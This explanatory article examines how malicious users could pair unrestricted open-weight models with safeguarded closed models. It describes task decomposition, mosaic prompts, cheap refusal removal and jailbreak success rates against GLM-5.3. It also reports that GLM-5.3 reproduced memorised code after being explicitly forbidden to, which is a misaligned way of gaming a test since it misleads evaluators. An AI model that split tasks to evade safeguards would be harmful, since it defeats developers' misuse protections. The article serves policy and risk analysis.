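# Open-weight models as the unrestricted component in AI misuse

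## What it means to combine an open and a closed model for misuse

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model can be used only through its developer's service, where the developer can filter requests, monitor use and cut customers off. Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Both kinds usually come with safeguards against misuse, but those on a closed model are much harder to remove.

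Safety tests mostly measure what a malicious user could get from one model at a time, but such a user can combine two. If a closed model refuses part of a task, the user can give that part to an open-weight model that refuses nothing and use the closed model for the rest. Splitting a task into steps for different models is called task decomposition. A workflow in which a closed model does some steps and an unrestricted open model does others is called a mixed pipeline. How concerning a mixed pipeline is depends on both models.

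### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training sets these numbers, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the company that made it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by how much of them the developer shares. The scale runs from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, programming interfaces and interfaces that let customers train the model further, to downloadable weights and finally to releases that also include the training data and code. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most such releases leave out the data and code, hence the narrower term "open-weight".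 The step to downloadable weights is the one that matters for misuse. The developer of a closed model "can update it, restrict it, or withdraw it" (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*) and can see who is using it for what, but nobody can recall the file once the weights are released.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

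Not everyone who uses an open-weight model downloads it. Hadley points out that cloud providers run these models for customers, and the provider is often the lab that made the model. These hosts can filter and keep logs much as the owner of a closed model can. The largest open-weight models also take expensive hardware and expertise to run and retrain. For that reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the governance group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, see the misuse of frontier-sized open models as mainly a worry about well-resourced actors. But they add that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the resulting model for ordinary users to download.

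### Which safeguards survive a download

Refusal training is the safeguard most users have encountered. The developer trains the model further on examples of declined requests, or on human ratings of its answers, until it tends to refuse harmful requests. This changes the weights themselves, but the safeguard is imperfect. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, leaves open whether such training methods can be made reliably robust.

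Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a current system that combines such filters with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so ordinary customers hardly notice it. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

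With account monitoring, the developer looks at everything a customer has done rather than a single request. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, think this is a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model, because an account may have made hundreds of queries and an analyst can take time to review them. The analyst may also have an attack to work back from. A user who fears suspension or prosecution may never attempt misuse.

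A developer with full control of a model can make its safeguards depend on one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a combination of trained refusals, live monitors, special access for trusted users and later enforcement against accounts. Without a monitor, the refusals scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on OpenAI's most severe biology prompts and 0.970 on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so even the trained refusals depend on who is asking.

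Few of a closed model's safeguards still apply when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine. A filter is a separate program that the user can leave switched off, and Casper and colleagues call disabling one trivial. The developer has no account to suspend and receives no record of the conversation. Refusal training remains because it is in the weights, and Tse and colleagues describe it as the only mitigation that still applies after release. But the user can change the weights too, and training on a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusal training. An open-weight model is unrestricted if it answers harmful requests, whether because somebody removed its refusals or because nobody trained it to refuse.

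Safeguards on open models are still useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* considers external filters worth releasing even though users can trivially disable them, because they guard against accidents, stop unsophisticated users, and give downstream developers something to build into their products. The institute thinks even better of keeping hazardous material out of the training data, which leaves the model with less dangerous knowledge to share. However, neither measure lets the developer monitor or intervene when someone uses the model.

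### Substitute and complement

Suppose a homeowner wants an extension, and part of the plan breaks the building code. The homeowner hires a good architecture firm, which can design foundations and a roof but will decline anything illegal, and a handyman who will take any job but doesn't know how to design a roof. If the illegal part is easy, such as a window where the code forbids one, the handyman can do it and the extension goes up as planned. The firm, which drew only the legal parts, may never find out. If the illegal part is the roof itself, the homeowner is stuck, because the firm will refuse to design it and the handyman lacks the skill.

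In a mixed pipeline the closed model stands in for the firm and the unrestricted open model for the handyman. (The handyman at least risks a fine. A file on a hard drive risks nothing, and its services cost only the electricity and the hardware.)

An open model can play two roles in misuse, and they are often confused. It can substitute for a closed model by doing the whole task alone, in which case closed models' safeguards don't affect the outcome. It can also complement a closed model by doing only the parts of the task that the closed model refuses.

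An open model can substitute for a closed one in a harmful project only if it can manage the hardest step. To complement the closed model, it needs to manage only the hardest step *that the closed model refuses*, provided the closed model can handle the others. That step may be much easier, so an open model too weak to be dangerous by itself can still matter. But if the closed model refuses the hardest step of the project, both roles require the same ability. This picture is simplified, since steps in real projects depend on one another and somebody has to fit the results together, but it is enough to show that the disagreements are about how often the difficult parts of a harmful task differ from the objectionable parts.

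The danger can also grow without any new open release. When a closed model improves, it can complete harmless steps that were previously too hard for it, which makes combining it with an old open model more useful for misuse.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) takes this combination as its main threat model, in which bad actors have both weaker open-weight models without guardrails and stronger proprietary models with safety training. The paper's reasons are that open-weight models had historically trailed proprietary ones on benchmarks by at least six months, and that modest further training removes their guardrails. According to the paper, the gap is closing. If it closed completely, bad actors would no longer need the proprietary model and could use an open-weight model alone, which would be worse. The case for studying mixed pipelines therefore assumes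 some capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

### Where the idea came from

The argument began with a single model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a model behind a filter and defined the filter as a function. Let *P* be the set of permitted strings of text. The filter passes a string *x* unchanged if *x* belongs to *P*, and otherwise puts some permitted string in its place, such as an apology. The trouble is that the filter judges strings one at a time. Write a forbidden output *w* as

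*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where each *e* is a part and *S* is the structure that joins the parts together. Every *e* may belong to *P* although *w* does not. A user who asks for the parts in separate conversations, and does the joining at home, ends up with *w*, and at no point has the filter had *w* in front of it. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, by which several robots each perform an innocent-looking act and a human being dies of poison.

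Their second argument came from computability theory. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can tell whether any given program's behaviour falls in a forbidden class, so a filter that screens programs by what they do cannot always be right. They admit that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. The mosaic argument doesn't depend on the theorem and has held up better.

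But the mosaic argument has a gap, which Glukhov and colleagues also point out. The user has to know *S* and which parts to ask for. Any model that can print the alphabet supplies every part of every forbidden text, but this helps nobody, because only a person who already had the text could put the letters in order. The argument therefore establishes that a filter cannot guarantee safety, but not how much uplift anyone gets, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Glukhov and colleagues say that practical risk needs a case-by-case assessment. They advise treating the matter as a security problem rather than a machine-learning problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. Those remedies depend on control over access to the model, which a closed provider has and the publisher of an open-weight model does not.

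Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar view by considering what information a model has about how it is being used. Their leading example is a phishing email, which tells someone that a deadline is near and asks them to open a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could be made to refuse phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model, and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places like email scanners.

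Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their view that safety is not a property of the model. Some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, is objectionable however it is used, so it makes sense for a model to refuse to produce it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, objects to blanket statements in either direction because some interventions work best at the level of the model. The two sides are not very far apart on misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of openness raises a harder problem. They suspect that open and closed release may not differ much in safety, and they name monitoring as the notable advantage of closed models. Combining the two kinds of model weakens that advantage. Monitoring was supposed to identify a malicious user from hundreds of queries, but the closed model now receives only the harmless ones, while the revealing ones go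 to an open model that nobody monitors.

In Glukhov and colleagues' version of splitting a task, the same model had to accept every part. The pairing of models came in 2024, when *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) dropped that condition. It sent hard but harmless steps to a closed model and easy but harmful steps to a weak open one, and its experiments found the combination more successful than either model alone. This puts more tasks within reach, because some of the parts can now be openly harmful.

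In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (January 2026) describe this concern as "ecosystem-level risks", which arise because an adversary can use other resources to do what a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would refuse to do. They trace the idea through Jones and colleagues to the work of 2023 and 2024, and extend it by using a closed model's harmless answers to train an open one. Developers have adopted at least part of the idea. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes harmful workflows that a user builds from "individually permissible steps" spread over several sessions, accounts, products and tools.

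If the risk lies in the combination, the value of a closed model's safeguards is harder to judge. A refusal may end a harmful project if no open model can do the refused step, but otherwise it may only delay the user by an afternoon while they download an open model and use that instead. The release of an open model weaker than the frontier is just as hard to judge. Tse and colleagues advise only light measures for models well below the frontier, on grounds of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. They may well be right, given how many unrestricted models people can already download. But an open model used alongside closed ones only has to be good enough for the steps they refuse, and its distance from the frontier does not show whether it is.

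## Why an unrestricted model is always available

An open model can take over a step that a closed model has refused only if it doesn't refuse the step too. Many developers of open-weight models train them to decline harmful requests, and if that training held, many pipelines that combine open and closed models would fail. Most people who worry about these pipelines assume that an open model that won't refuse is available. The evidence largely supports that assumption, although the model may be weaker or harder to run than users would expect from its download page.

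### What it costs to remove refusals

Sometimes an open-weight model complies with dangerous requests as released, so no one has to remove its restrictions. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, published a test of 15 open-weight models working as agents, meaning that they could use software tools as well as answer. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each model each request five times in a sealed environment and used other models to assess whether it had helped. On average the 15 models helped in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for the strictest to 44.2% for the least strict.

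Someone who wants a harmful task done cares more about whether any run works than about how many do. Over five attempts, the average model helped at least once with 28.8% of the requests, and the most permissive model with 68.3%. A user who chose that model and was willing to repeat each request would therefore have got help with about two thirds of them, without altering anything. Arena has not yet run the same test on closed models, so these figures don't show that open models are more permissive than closed ones. None of the three categories covers weapons.

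If the model still refuses, the user can change its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Cost was therefore no obstacle even then, but the work still required someone who knew how to train a language model.

That second hurdle is now much lower. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes software that automates the job and can finish in as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this was once work for a senior employee at a leading lab. Now, in Schwartz's account, anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. (A laptop like that can hold only a small model, which matters later.)

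The alteration also works on agents. Removing refusals was already known to work on models that answer single questions. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) altered models from four open-weight families with different internal designs and tested them on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. The models refused between 29% and 85% of the time before the change and between 0% and 3% afterwards, so the differences between families almost disappeared.

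### How much ability survives

Removing a model's refusals teaches it nothing new and seems to do little damage, so the altered model should still be useful. Refusals and knowledge are stored in the same set of numbers, but refusal training comes late, after the model has learned most of what it knows, and mainly changes when the model answers. Toh and Jain call this kind of safety behaviour shallow.

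Siu and colleagues found that their altered models largely kept their general knowledge, accuracy in using tools and knowledge of hazardous procedures. In three of the four families, the models also kept their resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. An altered version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate of harmful task completion, at 73%. The altered models refused almost nothing but were still limited by the abilities of the originals, so this model presumably attempted most of the remaining tasks and failed.

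The broadest test of this kind is *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026). In August 2026, the University of Waterloo announced in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026) that the international team had managed to modify all 21 of the open-weight models it tried. The team paired each model with nine ways of altering it and searched through many settings for each pair. To limit damage to the models' abilities, it discarded every version that scored more than a tenth below the original model on a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that began with 59% of answers right, for example, could fall no lower than about 53%. From the remaining versions, the team kept the most harmful one.

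The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how compliant, specific and convincing a model's answers to dangerous requests are. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of alteration. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

This is strong evidence about small models, but the word "leading" in the university's headline is a stretch. The main experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, and five of the 21 models are specially hardened versions of a single Llama model. The hardening made little difference to the worst case, except in one version that had already lost much of its ability. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored about as high as the smaller model from its family, and the one with 70 billion scored 0.93, against 0.83 for its smaller counterpart under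 the same treatment. Size has therefore offered no protection so far. Newer models don't appear to be different. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when Anthropic removed the restrictions from GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

### The supply of ready-made models

Most users don't need to alter a model themselves, because other people publish altered ones. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having no safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. NPR had counted over 6,000 in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. Casper (2025) put the number at roughly 7,000 in a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

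Those figures drop over the winter and then partly recover, almost certainly because the counts used different criteria and not because the supply shrank. NPR counted models altered by one technique, while the other two counts rest on different sets of labels. We can say with some confidence that there are several thousand of these models, and that the number in NPR's category grew about tenfold in roughly two years.

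A count of labels is a poor measure of the supply. It exaggerates the variety, because Toh and Jain note that a large share of the models on public sites are variants of a fairly small number of original releases. It also misses some models. Hossain and colleagues found that further training on harmless data raised harmfulness scores with little loss of ability, and Tse and colleagues warn that customising a model can unintentionally erode its safeguards. A company that adapts a model for its own business may publish one that refuses less than the original, with no mention of this on the download page. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of unrestricted models in cybercrime, describes the difficulty of identifying them among the vast number of hosted models as an obstacle to understanding them.

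Many people who make and use these models have no interest in crime. NPR mentions cybersecurity research, efforts to catch bad actors, and police forces that might want to simulate a terrorist attack. Some suppliers also regard publishing unrestricted models as a political cause. The developer of one widely used removal program told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which makes for a stifling intellectual climate. Such suppliers are unlikely to stop just because a model embarrasses someone.

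That leaves the platform to restrict these models. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can help with all three, but so can a lot of other software, and whoever removed the refusals may not have designed the model for any of them. The rule depends on the model's purpose, and the main evidence of that is the uploader's description.

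Enforcement appears inconsistent. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. It left up the same uploader's other unrestricted models, including a second altered GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Models that other uploaders marketed for attacks also stayed up. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one. Other removals may have gone unreported, but on the public record, uploaders do not need to give their models less explicit names to keep them available.

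Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. That seems right. If platforms deleted the ready-made copies, casual users would need more time to get an unrestricted model, and some would give up. Committed users would be affected much less, and the developer who spoke to NPR is already working to keep the program that removes safeguards available if platforms begin to take down altered models.

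### Why a release is permanent

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and anyone who has a copy can upload it again after Hugging Face deletes the page. Closed models can be tampered with too. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through a service that lets customers train it further. But in that case the provider can detect the attack and cut off the customer.

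The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, but Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers adopt it. This is a minor problem for ordinary faults, since businesses that rely on the model have good reason to install the new version. But such a fix does little to prevent misuse, because people who sought out a model that complies with harmful requests won't replace it with one that refuses them.

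Safety testing before a release is also less informative than it appears, because the developer tests only one particular file. Others then retrain it, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the results before using them. Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the original does not transfer to these modified versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends assessing the worst case for an open-weight model by analysing the harm it could do after somebody has trained it maliciously.

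Because open-weight releases accumulate and nobody can withdraw them, the best unrestricted model in circulation can improve but cannot get worse. This matters especially for mixed pipelines. A closed developer deciding what its model should refuse has to assume that a malicious user will have an unrestricted model at least as good as today's for as long as the closed model is in service. A pause in open releases would keep the best unrestricted model at its current level, but malicious users would still have it.

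### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee that an unrestricted model is available is strongest for small models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.78 trillion parameters, according to the machine-learning newsletter erogol. That is about forty times as many as the Llama model of 2023. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A $400 laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory, so its owner can run a smaller unrestricted model but not Kimi K3.

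People with money can rent a large enough machine, but they then depend again on a company that might keep records and close accounts. Criminals may be able to avoid this by taking over other people's machines. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters report by Vicens from January 2026, describes thousands of servers running open models outside the security controls of the major AI platforms. The researchers who found the servers identified hundreds of cases with the guardrails removed, and they warned that hackers could easily take over such machines. So there is computing power to steal, but these findings don't show that any of the servers could run a model as large as Kimi K3.

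The hardware limit matters only when the step a restricted model refuses requires a very large model. A small model may be able to write the one objectionable message in a scam. But if the step requires the best open model, far fewer people can run that model privately than can download it.

Altering a model can also make it much less capable. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability a model could lose and optimized only for the highest harmfulness score, one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. Such a model can still look dangerous on a harmfulness test, because a convincing answer may be wrong. Someone browsing for a ready-made copy sees a label and perhaps the uploader's own figures. The uploader of the second altered GLM-5.3, for example, claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, a figure that doesn't measure whether its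 answers are correct. An expert would soon notice a ruined model, but a novice, who has the most to gain from a model's help, is the least able to tell. This problem limits misuse only partly, because Siu and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues both show that a careful person can avoid the damage, and one such person can supply a working copy to everyone else.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Ready-made copies with the safeguards already removed eliminate much of the need for skill, though a user still has to get the model running and judge its output. As for incentive, surely most people who use an open model never want its refusals gone, and some who ask for something harmful drop the idea at the first refusal. But a person putting together a mixed pipeline has already been refused by a closed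 model and decided to carry on, so this limit offers little protection against them. It is hard to say how many such people there are, because those who run these models on their own computers leave no record with the developer.

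## How far open models trail closed ones in dangerous abilities

An unrestricted model is useful in a mixed pipeline only if it can do the step that the closed model refused. Researchers usually rate open models by their capability lag, which is how long they take to match closed ones. Published estimates run from about two months to about ten. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers tested and which dates they compared.

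### How to compute a lag

Pick a test and a score *s*, and find the date *T* on which each kind of model first reached that score. Then

lag(*s*) = *T*(open, *s*) − *T*(closed, *s*)

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give it 160 points on an index of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 157 in March and 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by about four months.

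Epoch AI's own figure is longer, although Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the same index and the same model. The difference seems to come from the starting date. Epoch AI published the estimate in mid-October, six to seven months after March or April. If you count back from today instead of from the open model's release, the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model.

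The lag at release measures how long defenders had to prepare. But someone building a mixed pipeline in October had an open model at 160 points and two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at 171, so the longer figure describes that person's situation better. Both figures are rough, since Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag for general ability than for cyber ability. Its summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap on its general index at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

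### Why estimates for the same model disagree

Several groups measured how far GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, trails closed models, and their estimates differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on mathematics, science, software and hacking for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb looked up the earliest closed model that matched GLM-5.2's score on a general index of ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

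| Source | Ability | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | All fields together | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

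One reason is the length of the task. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, at levels from technically minded novice to expert, while its long exercises require a whole attack on a simulated company network. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer long exercises than short tasks. It also can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model failed to sustain a long plan. The difference matters for a mixed pipeline because a closed model could perhaps help with the planning, if it agreed to, but would be less likely to agree to the attack step itself.

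The lag also varies by field, though not in a consistent direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, whereas Epoch AI found open models further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Some of that disagreement presumably arises because the two count months of lag differently. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months. A lag in one field is not a reliable guide to the lag in another, and AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other abilities.

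Public tests also understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. CAISI's results are consistent with this. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored only 41.7% while GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, so the private test was not simply harder for both models. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

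Some tests are too easy to show any lag. On one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. A long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with either of the two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker can therefore make almost two attempts with the open model for the price of one with Claude, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds after the first fails. The comparison is less favourable for an attacker limited to a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That lag may be more relevant for many of the casual users who download ready-made unrestricted models.

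### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai itself presented GLM-5.3 as a security risk. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, and would first give access only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

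Defenders can fix a flaw in a program once they know about it, but an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Z.ai's own scores, which put GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%). The first score alone would give a misleading idea of what the model offers an attacker.

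In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and given only a limited release, to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and conclude that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind.

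How close it comes to Mythos Preview is less clear. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 gives some sense of the gap Z.ai had to close. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed software and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test checks for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the share achieved across all 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

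In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If a doubling carried over to ExploitBench, which it may not, GLM-5.3 would be about level with GPT-5.5 and clearly short of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index gives the same order, with GLM-5.3 at 160, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to be a few months behind, and weaker at exploits than the best closed models of April.

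Even at that level the model can do real damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening the resulting web page would have sent a file from the user's computer to the attacker. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days.

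### What its refusals are worth

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Often no such technique is needed. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox work to the model as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused.

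GLM-5.2 was similarly permissive. It refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and well-known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. Z.ai had apparently trained the model to react to openly malicious wording, which a user can leave out. Users can also remove the refusals altogether, so all of these tests show the least help a malicious user could get.

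SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 also suggests that a capability lag understates how useful an open model is to a malicious user. CAISI measured what the closed models could do at their best by testing versions with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public doesn't get. A closed model may be four months ahead at building exploits, but a person whose requests it refuses can't use that lead directly, and for them GLM-5.3 may be the best exploit builder available. In that case the refused step is also the hardest, and the open model has to be nearly good enough to carry out the whole attack alone.

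### How far to trust the tests

Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits commercially from a finding that a cheap rival is dangerous. This is a good reason to be careful with the 64–100% figure, since Anthropic chose the attacks and used its own models for comparison. It is a weaker reason to doubt the finding about ability, because a company gains little by announcing that a free product has caught up with one of its own. Epoch AI and the Japanese institute, which don't sell competing models, also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. CAISI isn't a competitor either, though it belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival.

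GLM-5.3 sometimes relied on memory to reach correct answers. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Those runs did not forbid this, but in separate tests the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

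Memorisation casts doubt on high scores for finding flaws in well-known software. It casts less doubt on the lag between open and closed models, because Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, so it may raise both groups' scores. It also can't explain the Firefox results. Mozilla released those versions after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, so the new fixes cannot have been in the model's training data, even if the model knew the older code.

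Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once and refused none. Irregular had seen no better result from an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that the model still trails the leaders. Closed models began making this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. As in the British tests, the open model looks further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

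An open model that scores as well as a closed one may still be less useful to a real attacker. The networks in AISI's exercises have no defenders watching them, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the AI-made exploits then appearing in real attacks weren't very good. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome without success. Their figure of $1,000 for each version of Firefox also excludes preparation, which brought their total spending on that browser above $100,000. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but few such hackers could spend that much on preparation. Once someone else had paid to develop a working method, though, a criminal could copy it for much less.

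Benchmarks can also understate the danger. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, and that private AI help across many tasks could transform it. On this view, being able to build the most sophisticated exploit matters less than having a competent, unmonitored assistant, and open models were already competent enough before GLM-5.3. Records of actual attacks are the best way to test this argument.

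### Biology

Tests of GLM-5.2 measure its abilities much less exactly in biology than in hacking, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, while checking advice about a dangerous biological procedure takes an expert or a laboratory. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks.

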